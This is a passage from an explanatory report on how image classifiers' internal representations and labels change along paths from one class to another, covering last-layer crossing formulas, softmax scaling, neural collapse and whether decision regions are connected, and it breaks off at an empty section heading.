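# How a classifier's internal representation changes along a path from one class to another

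## What it means to move from one class to another

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of intermediate calculations. The numbers these calculations produce are the network's internal representation of the picture. If someone gradually alters a photograph of a cat until it becomes a photograph of a dog, the label switches at some point, and the internal representation changes along with the picture. The representation might change evenly, change abruptly where the label switches, or pass through a stage that matches neither cat nor dog. Which of these happens is still poorly understood, and it seems to depend on the part of the network being examined.

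How a representation changes between classes is a question in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Most interpretability methods describe a single input (for example, which parts of a picture raised the score for "cat") or a single direction among the activations, rather than the change between two inputs. Mahdisoltani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Through a Steerable Lens* that common methods can mark the influential regions of a picture but do not show what would have to change for the picture to move into another class.

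### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each picture is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or one point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space.

A classifier passes the list through a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then usually applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations. Together they form an activation vector, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's feature space. Every picture is therefore one point in pixel space and one point in each layer's feature space.

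*Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) examines a 20-layer residual network, a common design for image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10. The network's last hidden layer has 64 activations, h. A single linear map, z = hW + b, turns them into ten raw scores called logits, one for each class, where W is a table of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all ten exponentials, which gives ten positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so the label is the class with the highest logit.

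All the inputs that receive the same label make up a decision region, and the decision boundary is where two regions meet. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs at which the two logits are equal. Yousefzadeh also requires that no third logit be higher, since a tie between "cat" and "dog" doesn't affect the label if "bird" outscores both. We can track a path from a cat to a dog using the logit gap, the cat logit minus the dog logit, which is positive at the start and negative at the end.

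An image's distance to a class boundary depends heavily on the space in which it is measured. For the first test image in CIFAR-10, a cat, Yousefzadeh calculated the distance from its 64-number vector to the boundary with each other class. The nearest boundary is with "bird", at 2.546, followed by "dog" at 2.629 and "frog" at 2.711. The farthest is with "truck", at 3.849. These distances are substantial in that space, because 437 training images and 69 test images, all labeled "cat", are closer to this image than the bird boundary is. In pixel space, the same network's boundaries are very close to most images.

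This closeness makes adversarial examples possible. These are pictures changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to change the label. A counterfactual image differs visibly from the original, but only as much as the new label requires. For example, a cat gets a dog's muzzle but keeps its pose. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that both come from the same optimisation problem, which is to find a picture x that minimises r(x*, x) + λ·ℓ(f(x), y′). Here r measures the distance from the original x*, ℓ penalises any output of the classifier f other than the target y′, and λ sets the balance. If r is plain pixel distance, the solution tends to be an imperceptible pattern spread over the whole picture. A distance closer to human judgement favours a visible change of features. The nearest dog to a given cat,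 and any route between a cat and a dog, are therefore undefined until one chooses a measure of distance.

### Three places to draw the path

A path x(t) runs continuously from one point to another as t goes from 0 to 1. The simplest is the straight line, x(t) = (1 − t)·a + t·b, which mixes the endpoints a and b in changing proportions. The crossing point is the value of t at which the classifier's label switches. Researchers can connect a photograph of a cat to one of a dog in pixel space, in a hidden layer or in the code space of an image generator, and these three paths have little in common except their endpoints.

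In pixel space, the halfway point between two images shows both animals overlaid at half strength. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, rejected this kind of mixing for their experiments because it only superimposes the two originals. However, every point on the pixel path is a picture one can feed to the network without using a second model. The path can cross the class boundary more than once. For the network in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), the lines between most pairs of images crossed it once, but some crossed it several times. A line between two images of the same class can also leave that class and return. *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* (2020) reports this for residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports it for a small network on MNIST,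 a collection of handwritten digits.

To draw the path in a hidden layer, one runs both photographs through the network up to that layer and mixes the two resulting activation vectors. The remaining layers turn each mixture into logits, so the label at each point on the path is easy to read. Recovering an image from a mixture requires separate methods, because the network has no ready-made inverse and many pictures can share one activation vector. In a hidden layer too, points on a straight path can receive the wrong label, even when both endpoints belong to the same class. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) describes pairs of vectors for which this happened, while a curved path between the same two vectors kept the right label throughout.

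An image generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Researchers find codes that reproduce the cat and the dog, move from one code to the other, generate a picture at each step and show the pictures to the classifier. The halfway picture is then a single animal rather than an overlay of two, though the animal may look strange. Zaher and colleagues trained a generator of this kind, StyleGAN2, on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. They found that straight lines between codes gave pictures of ambiguous class midway, with warped shapes and deformed textures. They then kept the endpoints and bent the path to make it as short as possible under each of three other measures of distance. Pixel distance gave incoherent blends. Distance in the features of an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, did better but still gave fading and sudden changes of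 class. Distance in the features of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples gave the smoothest sequence. The differences between the paths are clear, although the comparison relies on looking at example sequences and the last measure is the one Zaher and colleagues propose.

A path through a hidden layer can also be a generator path if the generator takes the network's features as its code. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) mixes the learned representations of two real photographs in this way and generates the images in between, even for pairs as different as a bottle and a dog. The first and last images are also reconstructions rather than the original photographs, so an experiment that uses a generator measures the classifier's response to generated images at every step.

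### Straight in one space, curved in another

Suppose x(t) is a straight line in pixel space from picture a to picture b, and let h be the function that maps a picture to its activation vector at some layer. By the chain rule, the activation vector moves with velocity J(x(t))·(b − a), where J is the matrix of derivatives of h, which gives the sensitivity of every activation to every pixel. Because the network is not linear, J changes along the line, so the activation vector's path curves and its speed varies even though the picture changes at a constant rate. The length of this velocity is the representation speed.

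Turning is also easy to measure, as the angle between the two steps that connect three successive points on the path. An angle of zero means the path is straight. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) computes this angle for video frames, both in pixels and in a network's activations, and reports the difference. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) used a related measure and found that the feature space of DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, is highly curved. Both papers study scenes over time, not transitions between classes.

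Yousefzadeh drew a straight line in pixel space between two CIFAR-10 images and plotted its path through the 64-dimensional feature space, where it was far from straight. Both images are labeled "cat", so the bending has nothing to do with a change of class. Gradually removing some wires from behind a bird also produced a curve in feature space, though a gentler one. The halfway point between a cat and a dog therefore differs between pixel space and feature space, and a crossing point of t = 0.4 on one path cannot be compared with t = 0.4 on another.

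On a path between classes, a picture, vector or code changes, and one can observe any layer as it does. Some papers instead use "path" for the route of one fixed input through the layers. Lange, Kwok and Matelsky (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, treat a network's layer-by-layer computation as such a path, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) calls the sequence of an image's representations a "trajectory". Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, sort each layer's activations into clusters and describe an input by the clusters it falls into, for instance 2→5→1.

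### Three accounts of the transition

The literature has no settled list of the ways a transition could happen. The division below is this report's own and serves only to organize the evidence.

On the *threshold account*, the representation changes steadily all the way from cat to dog, and only the readout, which must name one class or the other, changes abruptly. Softmax can make such a transition look more sudden than it is. With two classes, the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the logit gap. If g falls at a constant rate from 10 to −10, the probability drops from 90% to 10% within about a fifth of the path. *Linking in Style* (2024) reports a similar pattern on paths between dog breeds. Images near the boundary were visually indistinguishable and standard measures of image similarity changed smoothly, while the predicted probability changed fast. However, those measures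 compare images, and a smooth series of images could still produce a jump in the classifier's activations.

Under the *stretching account*, such a jump is expected because the representation itself moves faster near the boundary, so two similar pictures on either side of it end up far apart in feature space. To test this, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used a generator to make gradual series of images between cats and dogs, and measured the distance between the activation vectors of neighbouring images in a small convolutional network. In the last hidden layer, the distance was large only for neighbours that straddled the two classes. The first convolutional layers showed no peak at the class boundary, and their largest jump came where a tongue appeared in the picture. The threshold account may therefore fit the early layers of a network whose last layers stretch. The tongue result also shows that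 the representation can move quickly because of a change in the images that has nothing to do with the label.

The choice of path limits what an experiment can reveal. A straight line within a layer has constant speed in that layer by construction, so stretching can appear only in later layers or in decoded images. In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) linearly mixed examples of different classes in pixels and at two hidden layers of early generative networks, then viewed the results as images. Mixing in pixels produced implausible intermediate images, whereas mixing at the deeper layer produced images that almost jumped from one class to the other. Since the mixing was linear, the jump arose in decoding the hidden representation back to pixels.

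On the *detour account*, the path leaves both classes and crosses an intermediate region. That region may belong to a third class. The CIFAR-10 cat described above is slightly closer to the bird boundary than to the dog boundary, so its path to "dog" could conceivably pass through "bird". The region may instead be off-distribution, with activations unlike any that natural images produce. The StyleGAN paper, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), gives evidence of something similar in generators, observing that features absent from both ends of a straight path between two latent codes can appear in the middle. For hidden layers, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes a geometry for DINOv2 in which moving the activations along a fixed direction first brings them closer to a concept but soon takes them out of the valid range.

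Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a cat/dog network on pictures with a coloured patch, usually red for cats and blue for dogs, and the network learned to use the patch and ignore the animals. In its last layer they found a red cluster, a blue cluster, and an in-between cluster of 847 pictures (416 cats and 431 dogs) with patches of mixed colours. This shows that the last layer of a two-class network can have a populated region that belongs clearly to neither class. It does not show that a transition between the classes passes through that region, because the pictures did not come from a path between them.

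## The last layer, where the transition can be calculated exactly

A single linear map turns the last hidden layer's activations into logits, so a few lines of algebra give the predicted label at every point on a straight path in this layer from a cat image to a dog image. In most other layers, finding these labels requires running intermediate points through the rest of the network.

### A flat boundary with one crossing

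If w and b stand for a class's weights and constant in the final linear map, the logit gap at an activation vector h is

g(h) = (w_cat − w_dog)·h + (b_cat − b_dog).

The points where g = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the feature space. Dividing g by the length of w_cat − w_dog gives the distance from h to the hyperplane.

Suppose a path runs straight from a cat's activation vector at t = 0 to a dog's at t = 1. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, and so does the gap: g(t) = (1 − t)·g(0) + t·g(1). Setting this to zero gives the crossing point:

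t* = g(0) / (g(0) − g(1)).

If the gap is 6 at the cat and −4 at the dog, the crossing point is 6/10 = 0.6. It comes after the halfway point because the cat is farther from the boundary than the dog. Calculating it requires only the logits of the two original photographs. The gap is also a sum with one term per feature, so each feature's contribution to the change of label is easy to calculate.

A straight path in this layer can't leave a class and come back to it. The "cat" region consists of the points where the cat logit is larger than every other logit. Each comparison limits the region to one side of a hyperplane, so the region is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If the label is "cat" at t = 0.1 and t = 0.5, it is "cat" everywhere in between. A straight path in pixel space can return to a class it has left, because the nonlinear layers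 bend the boundaries there.

### When a third class comes in between

The crossing formula compares only "cat" and "dog", but a third logit may be higher than both when they tie. Suppose the cat logit falls from 8 to 3 along the path while the dog logit rises from 2 to 7. The gap again runs from 6 to −4, and the two logits tie at 5 when t = 0.6. If the bird logit rises from 5 to 6 over the same path, it is 5.6 at the tie, higher than both. The label therefore changes from "cat" to "bird" at t = 0.5 and from "bird" to "dog" at t = 0.75. If the bird logit is one point lower throughout, it is only 4.6 at the tie, and the label is never "bird".

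The point where the cat and dog logits are equal is the only one that needs checking to tell whether "bird" becomes the top class anywhere on the path. The bird logit starts below the cat logit, and the difference between them changes at a constant rate, so if the bird logit rises above the cat logit before the tie, it is still higher at the tie. The same reasoning applies backwards from the dog end of the path to the tie.

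Some pairs of classes share no boundary in this layer. If the bird logit exceeds the average of the cat and dog logits everywhere, it exceeds both wherever they tie, so the "cat" and "dog" regions never touch. Any continuous path between them in this layer, straight or curved, must then pass through another class. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, conjectures that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, might have a boundary between two types of fish but none between planes and alligators. The preprint gives no count of such pairs, and its results section is only a placeholder.

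### Why the probability can fall suddenly

On the straight path, the features move at constant speed and the gap g falls at a constant rate, but the probability of "cat" falls at a varying rate. If only "cat" and "dog" matter, the softmax probability of "cat" is 0.9 when g is about 2.2 and 0.1 when g is about −2.2. In the example, g falls by 10 over the whole path, so the drop from 0.9 to 0.1 takes about 4.4/10, or 44%, of the path.

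Multiplying all the weights and constants in the final linear map by five doesn't change the activations. The crossing point also stays the same, because the factor of five cancels in its formula. But the gap now falls by 50 over the path, so the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1 within only 9% of the path.

| Position t | Logit gap | Probability of "cat" | Gap with logits five times larger | Probability of "cat" |
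|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% | 30 | above 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 88% | 10 | above 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | −1 | 27% | −5 | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | −2 | 12% | −10 | below 0.1% |
| 1 | −4 | 2% | −20 | below 0.1% |

An abrupt change in probability is therefore no evidence of an abrupt change in features, including in series of generated images like those in *Linking in Style*.

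Ordinary training tends to make the logits larger. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, higher confidence still lowers the training loss. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of a 110-layer ResNet was well above its accuracy, whereas the two closely matched in LeNet, an older five-layer network. To correct overconfidence, Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number T fitted on images held back from training. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), T is typically above 1, which brings the probabilities closer together.

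Temperature scaling leaves every label unchanged. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it when comparing models, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. The same problem arises when comparing how sharply two networks switch from "cat" to "dog", so their logits would first need to be on a comparable scale.

The crossing point also depends partly on the final map. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. The added number shifts the boundary. If the dog logit in the example is one point higher everywhere, the gap runs from 5 to −5 and the crossing moves from 0.6 to 0.5, even though the features haven't changed.

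Once the weights are known, the distance from a boundary can be converted into a range of probabilities. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Yousefzadeh calculated that any activation vector at least 5.07 from every boundary has a top probability of at least 90%, and that any vector within 0.42 of a boundary has a top probability of at most 60%. The average distance to the boundaries in this network is about 5, so the region where the top probability cannot exceed 60% is thin by comparison.

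### Where real images lie

The algebra gives a label for every point on the path, but it doesn't show whether any photograph has an activation vector there. Yousefzadeh's 2022 study of the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network examined where the images lie. For each image, it searched for the nearest point on the boundary with every other class. The search minimises the squared distance to the image's activation vector under three conditions: the two logits tie, no other logit is higher, and no activation is negative, since this layer's activations can't fall below zero. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the true minimum, which isn't guaranteed for the corresponding search in pixel space.

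The distance from an image to the nearest boundary is the radius of a ball around the image in which every possible activation vector gets the same label as the image. More than 68% of the test images lie inside the ball of at least one training image.

Yousefzadeh then compared this distance with the distance to the convex hull of the training set, which consists of all weighted averages of the training images' activation vectors. Every test image lies outside the hull, but most are close to it. The hull is nearer than the closest boundary for 78.3% of test images. The figures for individual images vary widely:

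| Image | Distance to nearest boundary | Distance to convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| First test image, a cat | 2.546 | 0.508 |
| Test image 732, a bird among parallel wires | 0.3745 | 2.143 |
| The same bird with the wires removed | 1.225 | 0.605 |
| Second test image | 2.494 | 0.845 |
| Adversarial version of the second test image | 0.0001 | 0.640 |

In pixel space the order is reversed, with the boundaries close and the hull far away. Moving each test image to the nearest point of the hull in pixel space cut the network's accuracy from above 90% to 33%. The same operation in feature space left its accuracy unchanged. In feature space, 78% of the training images that make up the nearest hull point share the test image's label, compared with 27% in pixel space.

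The other 21.7% of test images are closer to a boundary than to the hull, which Yousefzadeh treats as a sign of ambiguity. The bird among wires is an example, since no training image has similar wires. Removing the wires from the bird image moved its activation vector by 5.21, about twice the distance from the first test cat to its nearest boundary.

The adversarial versions were all closer to a boundary than to the hull, and a threshold on the distance to the boundary detected every one of them. This is partly because attacks such as DeepFool, one of the methods in the study, look for the smallest change that alters the label, so they stop just past the boundary. Yousefzadeh acknowledges that other adversarial examples might lie far from the boundaries.

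Closeness to the hull also doesn't show whether a point in the middle of a path between classes is near any training image. Every point on the straight path from a training image of a cat to one of a dog is a weighted average of two training vectors, so the whole path lies inside the hull, even though there may be no training image near the midpoint. For such gaps, Yousefzadeh later proposed measuring the distance to the nearest training image.

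Evidence suggests that such a gap exists around many boundaries. In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022), the final model gave almost all cats and dogs a probability close to one, which left no ambiguous training images for studying the boundary. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) generated borderline images for networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The activation vectors of these borderline images lay between the two classes, in a region separate from the training and test images. The midpoint of a path can therefore be off-distribution even when its label can be calculated exactly.

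### Neural collapse and the path between class means

Training often gives the classes a very regular arrangement in the last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image datasets. They continued training long after the networks classified almost all the training images correctly, and observed four tendencies that they named neural collapse:

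- The activation vectors of all training images in a class converge to their average, the class mean.
- The class means become equally far from their common centre and equally far from one another. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
- The weight vector of each class comes to point in the same direction as its class mean, measured from the centre.
- The network's label becomes that of the nearest class mean.

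These properties let us calculate the whole transition along the straight path from the "cat" mean to the "dog" mean. The nearest mean determines the label, so the label changes from "cat" to "dog" exactly at the midpoint, 0.5. No third label appears along the path, because the mean of any third class forms an equilateral triangle with the other two. The midpoint is half a side length from the "cat" and "dog" means, but 0.87 side lengths from the third.

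We can also calculate the logits. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the centre, is −1/(C − 1), or −1/9 for ten classes. If we scale the logits so that each class has a logit of 1 at its own mean, the cat logit falls from 1 to −1/9 along the path while the dog logit rises from −1/9 to 1. They tie at 4/9. The other eight logits, including those for "bird" and "truck", stay at −1/9 the whole way.

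Neural collapse rules out a detour through a third class on this path, but in a fully collapsed network the path still crosses a region with no training images. This region includes the midpoint, which, with ten classes, is only two thirds as far from the centre as the class means are.

Real networks only approximate this arrangement. In a fully collapsed network, an image at the "cat" mean would be equally far from all nine boundaries. For the first CIFAR-10 test cat in Yousefzadeh's network, the farthest boundary is about 1.5 times as far away as the nearest. The vision transformer comes closer to full collapse in one respect. Under full collapse, the difference between two classes' weight vectors would have the same length for every pair of classes, and in this network the lengths range only from 0.876 to about 0.969.

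The prediction is weaker for photographs outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the collapse on test images. The crossing formula still holds for two test photographs, since it needs only the linear map, but there is no reason to expect a crossing at exactly 0.5. Full collapse also requires prolonged training, although its trends appear earlier across many architectures, as *MahaVar* (2026) notes.

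The collapse can be partial even on training images. In the small ReLU networks studied in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025), the vectors of a class converge to one direction but can keep different lengths, and the directions of different classes are at right angles. If the final map treats both classes alike, a straight path from a cat vector of length a to a dog vector of length b crosses the decision boundary at a fraction a/(a + b) of the way along. If the cat vector is twice as long as the dog vector, the crossing is two thirds of the way along.

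Theorists have shown that the collapsed arrangement minimises the training loss under several sets of simplified assumptions. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends this to two of the main designs for image classifiers. However, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points to models in which a preference for fewer dimensions can make other arrangements better. Proving that an arrangement minimises the loss also doesn't show that training reaches it, and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) describes the onset of collapse as poorly understood.

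The choice of optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, affects whether collapse emerges. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out about 3,900 training runs, mainly with two small networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that collapse emerges with SGD and Adam but not with AdamW. Both Adam and AdamW use weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Adam includes this pull in the gradient, while AdamW applies it separately.

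Standard measures of collapse usually level off slightly above zero, which makes it hard to tell whether collapse has occurred. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a simpler test, which checks whether the class weight vectors add up to zero, as they must in a collapsed network. For a ResNet9 trained on FashionMNIST, their measure of this sum ended at 0.34 with Adam and 5.33 with AdamW.

The AdamW network still gathered each class tightly. Its measure of variation within classes fell by 97.2% during training, compared with 99.5% for Adam, but the mismatch between its weight vectors and the class means fell by only 45.2%, compared with 79.5% for Adam. In networks like this one, the classes are compact but less symmetrically arranged, so the halfway crossing is the less reliable part of the prediction.

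### What a line of pixels becomes in the last layer

All these calculations assume a path that is straight in the last layer. A path that is straight in pixel space usually curves there, as does the one Yousefzadeh plotted between two images of cats. The plot preserves each point's distance from both ends, so the path really does bend. On a curved path, the logit gap may not change at a constant rate, and it can reach zero several times.

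Yousefzadeh also made a path between the same two images in feature space, using optimisation at each step to find a picture whose activation vector was closer to that of the first test cat. The pictures gradually morphed from one image into the other, though not at a constant rate. The whole path stays inside the ball around the cat where every point is labelled "cat", so it crosses no boundary and gives no direct evidence about a change of class.

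*Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) studies mixup, a training method that mixes the pixels of two images and mixes their labels in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label of 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". The paper plots the last-layer activations of blends across classes for a wide ResNet and a vision transformer. In networks trained without mixup, the blends clustered loosely around the class directions, and the area between classes was noisy and full of blends near 50%.

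Mixup training made the paths much more orderly, but their shape depended on the loss function. With a squared-error loss, the activations of the blends were weighted averages of the class vectors, so a straight path in pixel space stayed roughly straight in the last layer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the blends formed channels along the decision boundary, and in some plots the points became sparser towards the unmixed images. Fisher and colleagues drew the mixing proportions evenly, so the representation in these networks seems to move fastest where the points are sparse, near the pure images, and slowest around the middle. This is the opposite of the stretching account.

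The blended labels may explain why the representation changes more slowly in the middle of the path. To assign a cat probability of λ to a blend that is a proportion λ cat, the network needs a logit gap of ln(λ/(1 − λ)). Going from 50% to 60% cat changes this gap by only 0.4, whereas going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4. Ordinary networks aren't trained on blended labels, so this explanation gives no grounds to expect the same slowdown in them.

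## Paths through pixel space: crossings, connected regions and the shape of the boundary

A straight line between two photographs in pixel space usually becomes a curve in the last layer. In a network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, that curve consists of straight pieces joined at corners, so one can still calculate the label at every point on the line exactly. This takes more work than it does for a straight line in the last layer.

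### A line made of straight pieces

A ReLU is on when it passes its input through unchanged and off when it outputs zero. As long as no ReLU changes state, the logits are an affine function of the pixels, meaning a weighted sum with fixed weights plus a constant, so they change at a constant rate along any straight line. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off states form a linear region, and *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* draws on earlier work showing that networks divide their input space into such regions. A straight line from a cat image to a dog image passes through a series of these regions, and the logits' rate of change can shift only at breakpoints, where the line crosses from one region into the next.

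One can find the breakpoints layer by layer. On the line x(t) = a + t·(b − a), the input to a first-layer ReLU with weights w and constant c is p + q·t, where p = w·a + c and q = w·(b − a). The ReLU changes state at t = −p/q, which is a breakpoint if it lies between 0 and 1. Between neighbouring breakpoints, the first layer's output changes at a constant rate, so the input to each second-layer ReLU also has the form p + q·t, with different values of p and q on each interval. Each second-layer ReLU can therefore add one more breakpoint within each interval. Repeating this up to the last layer gives the full list. Convolutions and average pooling add no breakpoints because they are affine. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, adds one wherever a different number becomes the largest.

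Calculating the logit gap at the two ends of the path and at each breakpoint is then enough to locate the crossings. The gap changes linearly between neighbouring points, so it crosses zero between them when its values there have opposite signs. The crossing formula for the last layer gives the exact position.

Suppose that the logit gap between "cat" and "dog" along a line is

g(t) = 1 − 6·relu(t − 0.2) + 10·relu(t − 0.5) − 12·relu(t − 0.8).

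Each term switches on at its own breakpoint and changes the slope from there on:

| Position t | Logit gap | Slope up to the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −6 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −8 |
| 1 | −1.2 | |

The gap reaches zero at 0.2 + 1/6 ≈ 0.37, 0.5 + 0.8/4 = 0.70 and 0.8 + 0.4/8 = 0.85. The label is "cat" up to 0.37, "dog" up to 0.70, "cat" again up to 0.85 and "dog" for the rest of the line.

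Checking only a few points can miss most of the crossings. At t = 0, 0.5 and 1 the labels are "cat", "dog" and "dog", so the label appears to change only once. A common way to locate a boundary is to keep halving the interval between a point labelled "cat" and a point labelled "dog". Here that search would find the crossing at t = 0.37 and miss the other two.

None of the three crossings falls on a breakpoint. Between breakpoints, the activation vector of every layer moves in a fixed direction at a fixed speed, so neither changes at 0.37, where the label first changes. If the stretching account is right and the representation speeds up near a boundary, a ReLU network can produce the speed-up only at nearby breakpoints, with the representation moving faster on pieces close to the boundary than on those farther away.

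Many newer networks, including vision transformers, use smooth activation functions where older ones use ReLUs. Their outputs have no exact breakpoints along a line through input space, so researchers sample closely spaced points instead.

### How often the label changes along a line

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* samples lines in this way for a network that distinguishes ships from planes in CIFAR-10. It spaces the points using a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the output can change, so that the output is nearly linear between neighbouring points. Most of the lines crossed the boundary once, and on those lines both images were typically far from the boundary. Multiple crossings were more common between test images than between training images, but the paper shows hand-picked cases and gives no rate.

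The network is an unusual image classifier, with 12 fully connected hidden layers and a smooth activation function. Its input is 200 wavelet coefficients, numbers that describe a picture's patterns at several scales. The network classifies 84% of test images correctly.

The paper reports that 89% of the lines between correctly classified test ships stayed in the "ship" region. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) estimates that a random mixture of two same-class images keeps the label about 80% of the time in networks trained on ImageNet. For a ResNet50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* finds that the straight line between two same-class images stayed in the class for 19 of 25 pairs. That last sample is small, but the share is between three quarters and nine tenths in all three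 set-ups, which are quite different.

Fawzi and colleagues give an example where the straight line between two images with the same label passes through four other classes.

Whether a line between two images of the same class leaves that class seems to depend on how similar the images are. With standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* finds no boundary between images of a class that are nearly identical or merely similar. The lines that left the class and returned joined dissimilar images, such as the two least similar pairs of aquarium fish in CIFAR-100. The paper gives these as examples and doesn't report a rate. Dissimilar images are also farther apart, so it is unclear whether the content of the images or the length of the line is responsible.

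None of these studies counts crossings on lines between two different classes for a ReLU network that takes raw pixels. The example with three crossings shows that such a line can cross the boundary more than once, but how often this happens in trained networks is an open question.

### Whether each class forms one region

A straight line between two images of the same class can leave the class and return, either because the class's region is bent or because the class consists of disconnected regions. Some other path joins the two images without leaving the class if they lie in the same bent region, but not if they lie in disconnected ones.

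Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths that join two images of the same class without leaving it. Their procedure takes the midpoint of the straight line between the images and, if the midpoint has the wrong label, moves it by the smallest change that restores the right one. It then samples points on the two segments that join the midpoint to the images. If any point has the wrong label, the procedure repeats on each segment. The result is a path of straight segments whose corners lie inside the class.

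They ran the procedure on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. One end of the path was always a real image. The other end was

- another real image with the same label,
- an image of a different class that an adversarial change had moved into the class, or
- random noise that they had changed in the same way.

The procedure found a path every time, and the paths were close to straight. The region for one label thus seems to be connected, and to contain ordinary pictures of the class, adversarial pictures of other things and even noise.

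A thousand random pairs set a fairly tight limit on how many images lie on islands away from the main region. If a small fraction q did, about 2q of the pairs would have one image on an island and the other in the main region. A thousand successes make a failure rate above 0.3% unlikely, so on average across classes, probably no more than roughly 0.15% of images lie on islands. This estimate assumes that the segments also have the right label between the sampled points, and it doesn't cover islands that contain no photographs.

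The region is connected but far from convex. Mixtures of two same-class images usually kept their label, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. In the ship network, too, chains of straight lines connect every pair of ships, although the least connected ship has direct lines to only 220 others. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* concludes that the "ship" region is star-shaped, but chains of lines do not establish this, because a star-shaped region must contain a single point with straight lines to all the others.

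Keeping the label is a weak requirement, since "dog" can be the top class with a probability of only 20%. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) instead look for paths on which the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the class's probability) never rises above 0.001, so the probability stays at 99.9% or higher.

They began with pairs of ImageNet images that GoogLeNet classified with near certainty. They found the point of highest loss on the straight line between the two images and adjusted its pixels to lower the loss, moving it only at right angles to the line. The adjustment was hardly visible, at 1–5% of the largest pixel value. Two straight segments meeting at the adjusted point joined the images at low loss, apart from small bumps under the threshold.

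Adversarial images were harder to reach from real ones. One example joined a real golf ball to a picture of a revolver that an attack had altered so that the network classified it as a golf ball. A path with a single corner still had substantial bumps, so it needed more corners. Vrabel and colleagues then measured the loss along straight lines between 5,000 pairs of real images and 5,000 pairs of one real and one adversarial image. For the real pairs, the median peak was 0.47 above the loss at the worse endpoint, so the probability of the class fell to about 63% of its value at that endpoint. For the mixed pairs, the median rise was 5.30, which cuts the probability to about half a percent of its value at the worse endpoint. Vrabel and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie nearer the edge of the class's region because they started out in another class.

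Part of this connectedness may not depend on learning. Vrabel and colleagues also took a ResNet18 with random weights, used optimisation to create two inputs that it assigned to the same class with near certainty, and joined them by a low-loss path of four segments. They conjecture that high dimension is the cause. In their argument, the input space is divided into tiny cubes, each marked with the network's approximate output. A cube in thousands of dimensions has so many neighbours that cubes with the same mark almost always link up. Their proof sketch assumes that the marks of neighbouring cubes are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

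### Whether the regions have holes

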